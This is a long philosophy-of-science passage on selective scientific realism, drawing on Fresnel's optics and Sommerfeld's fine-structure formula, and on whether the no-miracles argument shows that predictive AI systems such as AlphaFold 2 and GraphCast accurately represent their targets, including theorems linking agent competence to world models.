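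1. The rewritten theory is true exactly if the original has an empirically adequate model with the right number of things in it.
2. So beyond empirical adequacy, the rewritten theory tells us only how many things there are.
3. So this kind of structural realism differs from van Fraassen's constructive empiricism only in that claim about number.

The first step relies on Newman's trick. If there are enough unobservable things, we can always choose sets of them to play the theoretical roles.

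In *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, Zahar (2004) replies that the charge of triviality leaves out the central role of observation. The rewritten version of Fresnel's theory would indeed be false if the bright spot didn't exist. But van Fraassen also accepts everything the theory implies about bright spots, so this reply does not show that structural realists believe more than he does.

Lutz (2017) argues in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that our knowledge is far from trivial if it singles out one structure. We then know how the relations between objects are arranged, and the only thing we don't know is which object is which. This is a reasonable description of structural knowledge, but a realist still has to explain how this structure is tied to relations in the world rather than to ones we made up.

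Another reply is to count only natural relations, which would exclude the one between the spoon, the shoe and the Moon. Philosophers also appealed to naturalness against Miller's "Minnesotan" weather. But someone who knows that a relation is natural knows more than its structure. Dewar (2017) argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that the restriction would not help anyway, because even with it the rewritten sentence would be an implausible account of a theory's structural content.

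Some structural realists answer that laws also determine what would happen in other circumstances. We can use Fresnel's equations to calculate how much light the glass would have reflected at a different angle, but we can't calculate anything like that from the relation between the spoon, the shoe and the Moon. *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) discusses a view on which only this structure of possibilities and necessities is fundamental, but grants that it is hard to see how such a structure could be more fundamental than the objects that have it. An empiricist can also believe that the brightness would change with the angle in this way without believing in anything unobservable.

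It seems better to give up the claim that we know only structure. Fresnel had good reason to believe that lamps produce the quantity in his equations, that glass reflects part of it and that it affects our eyes. None of this is true of an arbitrary set of pairs. Fresnel was wrong about what the quantity was, but he knew more about it than its mathematical form.

### Derivations, detectors and manipulation

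Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos ask which assumptions a successful derivation needed. Kitcher calls these "working posits" and regards the others as idle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Psillos argues that realists need only show that the laws and mechanisms behind past successes have survived in current science. The derivation of the bright spot depends on waves that strengthen and cancel one another, and the first reflection equation needs only the two assumptions given above. Neither derivation needs an elastic solid. When George Green worked out in the late 1830s how waves should pass from one elastic solid into another, he got a different formula for one of the two kinds of light.

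Caloric can be treated similarly. Laplace's correction to the speed of sound works whether or not heat is a fluid, because compressed air warms up either way. Priestley's prediction of lead is harder to explain, because he derived it from a false account of what inflammable air does to calx. The true assumption that could have produced his prediction is the vaguer one that inflammable air can undo what burning does to a metal.

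Saatsi (2005) defends this kind of retreat in his doctoral thesis. He recommends believing in the properties that produced the success, even when very different things could have those properties. For example, the vibrating ether and the electric field both have the properties that Fresnel used to derive the reflection equations.

Anjan Chakravartty recommends believing in detection properties, the causal properties that our instruments respond to, and suspending judgment about the other properties a theory describes. A light meter responds to the intensity of light, and a polarizing filter lets us detect its direction of vibration, but no instrument responded to the stiffness of the ether. This rule avoids Newman's objection because it ties the equations to particular causes. However, we need a theory to know what an instrument responds to, and a physicist in 1850 would have said that the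 eye detects vibrations of the ether. Chakravartty answers that we should attribute to the cause only what the equations describing its detection require.

Ian Hacking's entity realism depends less on theory. He came to believe in electrons and positrons when he learned that physicists were spraying them onto a metal ball to change its electric charge. His rule is to believe in things we can manipulate well enough to affect something else. Physicists could do this with light but never with the ether.

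Hacking's rule can give us reason to believe that something exists even when we are badly wrong about it. Priestley was manipulating something real when he made lead, but it was hydrogen, not phlogiston. Drude was right that metals contain electrons but wrong about how they behave. Pizzochero compares such mistakes to the claim that Michele Pizzochero is ten meters tall, which is false but about a real person. The rule also gives us no reason to believe in things we can't manipulate, such as distant black holes.

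| Rule | What to believe | In Fresnel's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Structural realism (Worrall) | The equations | The formulas for reflected light |
| Working posits (Kitcher, Psillos) | What the derivation needed | Waves add and cancel; energy is conserved at the surface |
| Detection properties (Chakravartty) | What instruments respond to | Intensity and direction of vibration |
| Entity realism (Hacking) | What we can manipulate | Light exists |

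None of these rules supports belief in an elastic ether, but some support more of the rest of the theory than others. The working-posits rule explains the most about why the theory succeeded, so the most important question is whether that rule also works in harder cases.

### Sommerfeld's formula

Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained this by supposing that the atom's electron can have only certain orbits, each with its own energy, and emits light when it jumps from one to another. Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that one of hydrogen's spectral lines is really two lines very close together. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld, who later corrected Drude's theory of metals, explained this fine structure. He allowed the orbits to be ellipses and applied special relativity, which makes a fast electron heavier, so that each ellipse slowly turns. His formula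 for the energy of an orbit is

E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (n − k + √(k² − α²))²) − mc²

Here m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light and α is a constant of about 1/137. The number n identifies the energy level, and k, which runs from 1 to n, identifies the shape of the orbit. In the second level, the two possible shapes differ in energy by about one part in 75,000.

The formula gave many novel predictions, including ones for helium atoms with a single electron. It didn't predict which jumps occur, and physicists tried six versions of the extra rules for this without finding one that fitted perfectly. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, thinks realists can't use this as an excuse, because leading physicists of the time were satisfied with the theory.

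In 1928 Paul Dirac's theory of the electron led to exactly the same formula. In his theory the electron has no definite orbit and has spin, an angular momentum of its own. Physicists usually give spin as the cause of the fine structure. Sommerfeld knew nothing of spin or of the wave mechanics that replaced orbits. *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) reports that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a "miracle", while Erwin Schrödinger considered it an accident.

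Many physicists think that two errors cancelled in Sommerfeld's theory, as they did in Drude's. Schrödinger's failure is good evidence for this. He tried to combine wave mechanics with relativity but left out spin, and correcting only one of Sommerfeld's two omissions made the prediction wrong. *The Dirac equation* (2025) gives his result, which is Sommerfeld's formula with k − ½ in place of k. This makes the splitting in the second energy level 8/3 times too large.

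Vickers (2010), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, concluded that realists almost certainly could not explain this success by the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions. By 2018 he had changed his mind, for three reasons:

- **Sommerfeld's mechanics left out only idle structure.** Dirac's theory still yields the formula when physicists simplify it by letting Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, go to zero.
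- **Dirac did not assume spin either.** It came out of his attempt to make quantum mechanics relativistic, just as the turning of the ellipses came out of Sommerfeld's attempt to make Bohr's theory relativistic.
- **Spin and the turning ellipses play the same role.** The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn showed that Sommerfeld's method of making the turning disappear, by describing the atom from a rotating viewpoint, has an exact counterpart for spin in Dirac's theory.

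Vickers also argues that nobody can take spin out of Dirac's theory to see what error its absence would cause, so we shouldn't think of two separate errors that cancel. He sets Schrödinger's attempt aside as not properly relativistic.

This last step is doubtful. Schrödinger's equation is wrong for electrons, but physicists use it successfully for particles without spin, such as pions, which can also be bound to a nucleus. Sommerfeld's derivation used nothing about the electron except its charge and mass. With a pion's mass instead, the formula gives the wrong splitting. Relativity alone therefore doesn't guarantee his result. He was lucky that electrons have the spin they do, even if Vickers is right that Sommerfeld's theory shared a good deal of structure with Dirac's.

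Vickers's advice about belief doesn't depend on this step. He points out that several sets of assumptions lead to the same energies. For example, adding a half to each of Sommerfeld's quantum conditions doesn't change the energies that Bohr had found. When more sets of assumptions lead to a prediction, a false theory is more likely to make it, so the prediction's success should raise our confidence less. Vickers also gives up the sharp division between working and idle parts. In his view, Sommerfeld's success should have made physicists much more confident in the mathematical structure and slightly more confident in the orbits.

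### The charge of hindsight

Kyle Stanford objects that realists identify the parts that produced a past theory's success only after they know which parts survived. They use current science to decide both which parts of Fresnel's theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two would match even if success had nothing to do with truth. If scientists at the time could not have identified the parts that produced the success, we can't tell which parts of our own theories to believe.

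Stanford thinks scientists of Fresnel's day would have found it unintelligible to accept that light is a wave but deny that there is an ether. The history supports him to some extent. Even Maxwell wrote in the 1870s that a material substance undoubtedly fills the space between the planets.

A calculation shows how the success could have misled them. Suppose physicists give the wave equations a probability of 0.1, and give the bright spot a probability of 0.9 if the equations are right and 0.1 if they are wrong. They believe that waves need a medium, so they give the ether a probability of 0.9 if the equations are right and 0.3 if they are wrong. When Arago finds the spot, the probability of the equations rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and that of the ether from 0.36 to 0.6. The ether's probability rises only because physicists assume that waves need a medium, which the bright spot does not test.

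An earlier paper by Vickers proposes a "recipe" for identifying at least some of a theory's working and idle parts in advance. His later work on Sommerfeld uses a similar test. If two different assumptions would serve equally well at some step of a derivation, the derivation's success gives us little reason to prefer either. We can apply this test without knowing which theory will come next.

Physicists in the 1830s could have checked which parts of Fresnel's theory produced its success. James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann assumed, against Fresnel, that the ether is equally dense everywhere and that it vibrates at right angles to the direction he had supposed. They still derived the same equations for reflected light. Anyone who compared the derivations could see that the success did not show how dense the ether was or which way it vibrated. All three men assumed that there was an ether, so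 the comparison gave no reason to doubt its existence.

Vickers replies to Stanford that he is recommending what scientists should believe, not describing what they did believe. He thinks we have learned from quantum mechanics to be more cautious about physical pictures. This is a sensible lesson for fundamental physics, though scientists learned it only after a century of mistakes.

The test also has a limit at the other extreme. We can keep replacing the assumptions of a derivation with weaker ones until only the prediction itself is left, and then we believe nothing that van Fraassen would not. Realists have to stop earlier, at assumptions that still explain the result. They have better reason to stop at an assumption that contributes to several different successes. The principle that light waves add and cancel explains the bright spot, the fringes at the edges of shadows and the colors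 of soap bubbles, while an assumption designed to yield only the bright spot would explain neither of the others. (With a neural network, researchers can also alter a part and see whether the outputs change.)

A theory's success supports the assumptions it depended on, which are usually only part of the theory. Before crediting an assumption, we should ask whether the prediction would still follow if we replaced it with a weaker or rival assumption. Fresnel's successes strongly supported the claims that light behaves as a wave and that its energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude. They gave much less support to the claim that an elastic solid fills space, because his predictions would have been the same without it.

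## The no-miracles argument applied to scientific AI systems

Fresnel wrote down his assumptions, so other physicists could check which of them his predictions needed. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, has no written list of assumptions. It consists mostly of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs were good. Yet it predicts extremely well, and biologists often say it contains an accurate picture of the proteins.

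In 2024 the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel asked whether the no-miracles argument supports this way of talking. They concluded that if the standard argument is sound, then a version for AI systems is sound too, but they do not claim that the standard argument is sound. They point out that an anti-realist could use their result against realism by arguing that the AI version is absurd and that the standard one must therefore be unsound.

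### Accuracy in place of truth

Their argument concerns any predictive AI system that scientists use:

1. If the system accurately represents what its task is about, it will probably succeed.
2. If it does not, it will probably not succeed.
3. So if it succeeds, it probably represents its target accurately.

Success means making many correct novel predictions. As in Dawid and Hartmann's version of the argument, all three probabilities are conditional on how often systems of this kind succeed. This frequency is meant to supply the missing base rate.

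Rowbottom and colleagues replace approximate truth with accuracy because a network contains no sentences that could be true. Scientists already describe models as more or less accurate. For example, a pendulum with friction and a regular push is a more accurate model of a grandfather clock than a frictionless pendulum is.

Some philosophers object that a model represents something only because a scientist intends it to. Ronald Giere argued that any two things are similar in some respect, so somebody has to decide which similarities matter. He added that similarity runs both ways and representation does not, since a sitter resembles a portrait without representing it. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that a representation has to be about something, but that this does not require anyone's intentions. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain stand for a corner of its maze, though nobody decided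 that they should. Naturalistic theories of mental content explain such cases by what causes the brain state, how its structure matches the world, or what function it serves. If a theory of this kind is right about brains, it may also apply to trained networks.

Another difficulty is that nobody can point to a theory inside AlphaFold 2. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that a theory never predicts anything alone, a point Lyons made about Newton's laws. When Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unseen planet from disturbances in Uranus's orbit in 1846, he used Newton's laws along with estimates of masses, a model that treats planets as points, and several mathematical approximations. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that the no-miracles argument has always been about everything that produced the prediction. In an AI system, that means whatever turns inputs into outputs.

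This makes the argument easier to apply, but it also weakens the conclusion. Le Verrier based his first estimate of Neptune's distance on the Titius-Bode law, which is badly wrong for that planet, and astronomers found it anyway. So a set of assumptions can be accurate enough as a whole even though one of them is far off. Someone who learns only that AlphaFold 2 is accurate overall has no reason yet to trust any particular part of it.

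The AI version has one advantage over the original. A laboratory can record every network it trains, including the failures, whereas Magnus and Callender doubted that anyone could do this for theories. But premise 2 still assumes that inaccurate systems rarely succeed.

### What AlphaFold 2's success would show

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids and from related proteins in other species. Its first stage, the Evoformer, produces two tables of numbers, one describing the sequence and its relatives and the other describing the relative positions of each pair of amino acids. A second stage turns these tables into positions in space, and the system refines the result several times. In CASP14, a contest that compares predicted structures with ones measured in laboratories, AlphaFold 2's median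 error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

Rowbottom and colleagues think AlphaFold 2's predictive success would be very unlikely if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by assigning them distances that no real object could have. They argue that its training doesn't explain the success instead, because an identical system that popped into existence on DeepMind's servers without any training would predict just as well. Leplin's reply about the tennis players makes the same point. They add that the argument shows that the system represents proteins accurately, but not how it does so.

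The argument's conclusion depends on what the system is supposed to be accurate about. If it is the final positions of the atoms, then accuracy is the same thing as success, and the conclusion only restates the premise. Musgrave found the same circularity in explaining empirical adequacy by empirical adequacy. The conclusion becomes substantial if it concerns something the system computes along the way, such as the Evoformer's table of pairs. Rowbottom and colleagues suggest that a scientist could use the Evoformer's output to narrow down a protein's possible structures, which researchers can test. Even this would be accuracy about the folded shape, which a system could have without containing any information about the forces that fold the chain.

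### Quasi-representations

Many philosophers were unwilling to say that a network's numbers are about anything. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) therefore defend a weaker argument that concludes only that successful systems contain quasi-representations. A quasi-representation is an internal structure that would count as a representation if it were also about its target. For example, if lines scratched into a rock by wind and rain matched the streets of a nearby town, a visitor could use the lines to find the station even though they are not about the town.

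Their main claim is that the new argument is more plausible than the 2024 version because it assumes less, and that it has whatever force no-miracles reasoning has elsewhere. Anti-realists and selective realists can also accept the argument, because quasi-representation can be a very thin notion.

Their example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts global weather. Craig (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, gives a hint of what its internal structure might track. GraphCast's early layers make changes on large spatial scales, and later layers on smaller ones. We might expect this if the system worked out the broad weather pattern before the local details, though the order of the changes doesn't show how accurate they are.

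Quasi-representation may be so thin a notion that it is empty. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel deny that their argument is trivial, and they count the thinness as an advantage. Whether they are right depends on what conditions a structure must meet to quasi-represent a target. If it only has to match the target under some way of pairing up their parts, Newman's objection applies. A network with millions of numbers contains a match for almost anything, such as the streets of Paris, so every large network would quasi-represent almost anything.

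Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, suggest a more demanding reading, on which a quasi-representation is a compressed description that captures regularities in the data. A system that stored every past weather map and looked up the closest one would not have a quasi-representation in this sense, because it would not have compressed the data.

We can also require the system to use the match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt such a condition for representations in neural networks. Suppose some of GraphCast's numbers match the position of a storm. If researchers change those numbers to the values they would have for a storm further west, the forecast should change accordingly. If it doesn't, the match contributes nothing to the system's success, just as Fresnel's elastic solid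 contributed nothing to the success of his theory. With this condition, the claim that a successful system contains quasi-representations is substantial and could be false.

If we give up aboutness, the argument still requires someone to state which quantities the network's numbers should match, and how closely. The scratches on the rock are not about the town, so they cannot be mistaken about it. We can call them accurate only after we have chosen to compare them with the town, and the same is true of a network.

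Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a much stronger conclusion from success. They argue that it would be miraculous for networks to predict so well unless their internal representations corresponded to real things and their computations to real laws. They also apply the argument to researchers' accounts of how networks work. On their view, if an account correctly predicts a network's internal activity at each layer, and holds up when the researcher alters that activity, it is probably close to what the network does.

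The second application is more convincing than the first because a researcher can inspect and change every number in the network, which no physicist can do with the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also infer that each network has a single correct internal explanation. Success does not show this, since Fresnel and MacCullagh derived the same equations from different assumptions about the ether.

### When a network's correct answer is a prediction

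All these arguments rely on novel predictions, but engineers call every output of a network a prediction, even when the network was trained on the same input. Success on training data is very weak evidence of approximate truth. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which networks learned to reproduce random labels perfectly, although the labels had no pattern to discover.

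Pizzochero and Ratti adapt Roger White's definitions to identify which outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense. White compared theorizing to taking a theory off a library shelf. Training similarly selects one setting of a network's parameters from all the possible ones. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not. An output is correct if it matches an independent standard, such as a pathologist's diagnosis.

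By these definitions, a correct answer about a new image seems to be a prediction, but Pizzochero and Ratti count it as an accommodation. They think training selects a network for the patterns it captures, not for its answers to individual images, and a new image from the same source as the training images contains the same patterns. They borrow the idea of a real pattern from Daniel Dennett, who considers a pattern real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every piece. For example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, but if the picture shows five evenly spaced bars, we can describe it in fewer.

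They illustrate this with a network trained to detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. They trained it on small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital, each labeled by whether pathologists had found a metastasis in it. They then tested it on two slides from the same hospital that they had kept out of training, and on all 34,904 images from a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. The second test involves a distribution shift, meaning that the test data differ from the training data.

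The network's reported AUC, the chance that it rates a random image with cancer as more suspicious than a random image without, was 0.98 at the hospital that supplied its training images and 0.94 at the second hospital. Guessing gives 0.5. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the network had learned some patterns specific to the first hospital's procedures and some that both hospitals share, which presumably relate to cancer. A correct answer about an image from the second hospital is then partly an accommodation, because training selected the network for fitting the shared patterns, and partly a prediction, because the second hospital's staining is new to it. A pure prediction would involve no familiar patterns, and they think the network could get it right only by luck.

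### The prediction score

Pizzochero and Ratti also propose a way to measure where an output falls between accommodation and prediction. Just before its final step, the network has turned each image into a list of 512 numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. They scale each list to length one and find the k training images whose points are nearest to that of the new image. The prediction score is

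S = (average distance to the k nearest training images) / √2

A score of 0 means that the network treats the new image exactly like a training image. A score of 1 means that it treats the two as having nothing in common.

With k = 10, correct answers about the second hospital had a median score of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for wrong answers, and nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21. The network was also less confident in correct answers with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most of the network's successes are close to accommodations, and that it tends to fail on the cases that would be closest to predictions.

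Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a Meta network with 650 million parameters that was trained on tens of millions of protein sequences to fill in missing amino acids. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins added to a curated database in 2026, hid 15 percent of the amino acids in each, and asked ESM-2 to restore them. It got 5,583 right. Because the full training set was too large, they compared the proteins with a sample of 10,000 older sequences, and found a median score of 0.17 at k = 10. They take this to show that even a large model in scientific use mostly accommodates.

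Pizzochero and Ratti use these results to construct a dilemma for the AI version of the no-miracles argument. If success requires novel predictions in the strict sense, then AI systems almost never succeed, and premise 1 is false even for accurate ones. If any correct answer about an unseen input counts as success, then a network could succeed by learning how one hospital stains its slides, and its success would not show that it had learned anything about cancer. They accept that testing under distribution shift helps with this second problem, but argue that the correct answers are still mostly accommodations, which selection explains without any appeal to accuracy.

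### Whether selection explains success elsewhere

The strict sense of "prediction" is too strict. Suppose that Musgrave's scientist fitted a straight line to two measurements and the third then fell on it. The third follows the same pattern as the first two, and she chose her formula to fit that pattern, so by Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion the result should be an accommodation. But she did not know that the pattern would continue, and the measurement could have shown that it didn't. Their criterion uses information available only after the test.

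They foresee a similar complaint about general relativity, since the bending of starlight depends on gravitational structure that was already present in older data. They answer that Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence principle, whereas the constraints on a network are generic. That description is fair for their cancer classifier but fits AlphaFold 2 less well, because its designers built in knowledge about proteins and geometry. Their answer also doesn't help with the straight line, which isn't based on deeper principles.

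Selection also fails to explain the result in the second hospital. Suppose that half of the networks that do well in the first hospital rely on the color of the stain and half on the shape of the cells. Both kinds do equally well there, so the first hospital's images give no reason to prefer either. If a network that relies on color has a 0.1 chance of also doing well in the second hospital, and one that relies on shape has a 0.8 chance, then success in the second hospital raises the probability that a network relies on shape from 0.5 to 0.89.

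Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success under distribution shift should raise our confidence that a network has captured the shared patterns. This is nearly all that a realist about AI systems needs. The no-miracles argument requires only that success be much more likely for accurate systems than for inaccurate ones, even if it is not astonishing. When a network trained on slides from one hospital also works at a second, training explains why it captured some pattern that works at the first. It works at the second because that pattern also holds there, which is a fact about the tissue or the slides that training did not guarantee.

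The other half of the dilemma remains, because ordinary tests on held-out data cannot separate a network that has learned about cancer from one that has learned about stains, and engineers report many successes of this kind. The second hospital provides only a limited test, since both hospitals use the same two dyes and the network may still rely on something they share other than cancer. The drop from 0.98 to 0.94 is also larger than it looks, because the network ranked about 2 percent of pairs wrongly in its own hospital and 6 percent in the other. This suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to its own hospital, though the first figure is uncertain by about two points.

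### What the prediction score measures

By Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion, correct answers about the first hospital are almost pure accommodations and those about the second are mixed. A good measure of the difference should give the second hospital clearly higher scores. But the median is 0.10 for both hospitals at k = 1, and at k = 1,000 it is 0.18 for the first and 0.19 for the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that the answers about the second hospital are close to accommodations.

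Another explanation is that the score measures distance between images as the network encodes them, after it has discarded whatever it treats as irrelevant. A network that learned to recognize cancer perfectly and ignore staining completely would encode images from the two hospitals in the same way, so its answers about the second hospital would get very low scores. The better a network performs at a new hospital, then, the more its successes look like accommodations. Comparing the images before the network processes them would better show how new they are.

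The link between high scores and errors is also less surprising than it seems, because the network's answer and its confidence depend on the same 512 numbers as the score. An image whose numbers are unlike those of any training image will often fall near the boundary between the two answers, where the network is unsure and often wrong. The score is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it does not show how much of a correct answer is due to selection.

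Another problem with the ESM-2 test is that Pizzochero and Ratti represent each protein by an average over all its amino acids. Every hidden amino acid in a protein therefore gets the same score, even though some may be easy to guess from the protein's close relatives and others hard. As Pizzochero and Ratti note, most proteins new to the database are relatives of old ones, so the test involves a smaller shift than the five-year gap suggests.

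Pizzochero and Ratti do allow that networks can be novel in another way, by connecting inputs to outputs that no theory had connected, or by connecting them more reliably than existing theories or by a different route. Their classifier works from pixels, which are not part of pathologists' criteria. Such novelty gives scientists good reason to be interested in these systems, but a new route to an answer, like any other, may or may not be accurate.

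### Doubts that networks represent their targets

Several philosophers doubt that a network represents its target at all, or at least in any detail. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that a network as a whole represents something, because scientists interpret its inputs and outputs as features of the world. But he finds no good general reason to think its parts stand for parts of the target, and he describes a network's ability to represent as "largely global". He compares networks to lattice gas models, in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid. Such a model reproduces the large-scale flow of a real fluid, but its grid does not describe the fluid's structure.

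If Duede is right about a particular network, selective realism can't be applied to it, because it has no parts to credit for its success. We could say only that the network as a whole turns inputs into the right outputs, which just means that it succeeds. But his claim is about what we are entitled to believe in general, so evidence could still show that a particular network contains parts that track parts of its target.

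Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that when scientists reason with an ordinary model, they interpret its parts. In a linear model of house prices, for example, one number is the effect of an extra room, and we can use it to think about houses. With a generic network, scientists only read off the output and believe it. Emily Sullivan has argued that networks represent their targets in the way simple toy models do, even though the networks resemble their targets very little. Kieval replies that scientists interpret the parts of a toy model too, and that the notion of representation would be close to trivial if reading off an answer were enough for it.

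He thinks a network's design can partly make up for this. AlphaFold 2's designers made its estimated distances respect the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two amino acids is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Constraints like this give a network an inductive bias, a tendency to adopt certain kinds of rule when data are few. If the bias fits what scientists already know about the target, they have some reason to expect the network to learn patterns that hold beyond its training data.

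Kieval asks when scientists can use a network to reason about the world. The no-miracles argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a network could contain very accurate information that no human can extract. But his point about design bears directly on premise 2. A generic network can fit its data in a vast number of ways, and many of them are wrong about everything outside that data. If the designers rule out many of the wrong ones in advance, a network that succeeds is more likely to be accurate. The triangle inequality rules out relatively little, since it holds for any three points in space, not just those in proteins.

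### Accurate in patches

Freeborn begins from two common reactions to AI systems. People take a network's success at something difficult as a sign that it understands, and the same network's failure at something easy as a sign that it understands nothing. He proposes that both reactions are partly right, because understanding comes in degrees.

On Freeborn's account, a system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable links connect that model to the target, and if the model supports reliable predictions. Understanding ranges from none, in a system that has only memorized its data, to a great deal, in one that captures how things depend on each other in a compact form and predicts well in many different conditions. Freeborn thinks that many networks meet these conditions to some extent, but that their understanding is usually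 "fractured", meaning that their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the subject, and that they handle different cases with separate pieces that each work locally rather than with the few general principles a scientist would look for.

One of his illustrations is a small network that learned the shape of a hilly surface. The true surface comes from a short formula with cosines and exponentials. The network had 697 adjustable numbers and learned from 262,144 points within a limited region. It reproduced the hills quite well by joining many flat pieces, but nothing in it corresponds to a cosine. Because it has only finitely many pieces, its surface must become flat far enough outside the region, while the real one continues to ripple.

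It would be right to infer from the network's success that it is accurate about heights within the region, but not that it had found the formula. The problem is that a collection of local pieces gives no reason to expect accuracy beyond the tested conditions. The difference between the network's internal variables and ours is not a problem in itself.

Weather forecasting may be a real example. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues note in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models have overtaken the leading physics-based systems on various standard tests. But when the weather broke records, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts consistently did better than GraphCast and the other AI models they examined.

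## Theorems that derive a world model from competence at many goals

A system like GraphCast can succeed in one range of conditions and be inaccurate in another, so it would help to know how much accuracy a given range of successes requires. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this for agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. According to these theorems, an agent can do well at a varied enough set of goals only if its choices contain accurate information about how its environment responds to its actions.

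### The good regulator theorem

An early theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators that respond to events in a system to keep some outcome steady. For example, a heating controller responds to the weather outside to keep a room's temperature steady. They counted a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies. By this standard, a controller that always kept the room at 40 degrees would be optimal.

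To prove the theorem, suppose that on cold days an optimal controller sometimes sets the heat high and sometimes low, and that these settings lead to different room temperatures. If it used the setting that gives the more common temperature more often, the temperature would vary less, so the controller was not optimal. On any given kind of day, all the settings it uses must therefore lead to the same temperature, and using only one of them would work equally well. The simplest optimal controller thus follows a fixed rule that assigns one setting to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby call such a controller a model of the system.

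This is a very weak sense of "model". As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the rule could assign the same setting to every kind of weather. That might be optimal in a well-insulated room, even though the controller would contain no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that more complicated regulators can be optimal without being models. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that their paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper its author has seen. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

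Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that uses a different notion of model. Whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as the agent receives new input. This covers every good regulator, but the beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the agent. They may also be trivial, so the theorem is of little use for inferring accuracy from success.

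### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion by requiring success at many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. For example, the command "forward" takes the robot in the corridor from position 4 to position 5 with probability 0.9. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

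The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also specify an action. An agent may have to complete a series of these simple goals, called sub-goals, such as reaching position 7, then position 2, then the charger. The number of sub-goals in the series is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer several alternative series, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one.

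The failure rate, written δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.25 reaches it with probability at least 0.6. This limit must hold for every goal up to some depth n. Richens and colleagues also assume the agent is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random.

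By a world model they mean an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on the error. Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. They prove that the agent's choices alone determine estimates that satisfy, for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose we want to find out from the robot's choices how often "forward" takes it from position 4 to position 5. We offer it two goals that both require it to go to position 4 and command "forward" ten times, returning to position 4 after each attempt. It achieves one goal if at most k of the attempts take it to position 5, and the other if more than k do. It has to choose a goal with its first move, say forward for "at most k" and back for "more than k". After that, it can do nothing to improve its chances except make the ten attempts, which it can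 always complete because there is no time limit.

If the true probability is 0.9, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 9 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | at most 10 |

An optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 9, so we estimate the probability as 9/10. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which never differs from the average by more than one.

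Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because the robot would also switch at 9 if the probability were anywhere between about 0.84 and 0.93. A less competent robot might switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could choose "more than 9" when k is 9, because that option's 0.35 chance of success is more than half the better option's 0.65. It would then switch at 10, and we would estimate the probability as 1.

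To derive the general bound, Richens and colleagues show that at the switching point k, the chance of at most k successes and the chance of at least k successes are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from an average, so k must be within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of successes in N attempts. Dividing by N gives the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first move takes one, so N attempts require a depth of n = 2N + 1. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives their formula.

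### How accurate the recovered model is

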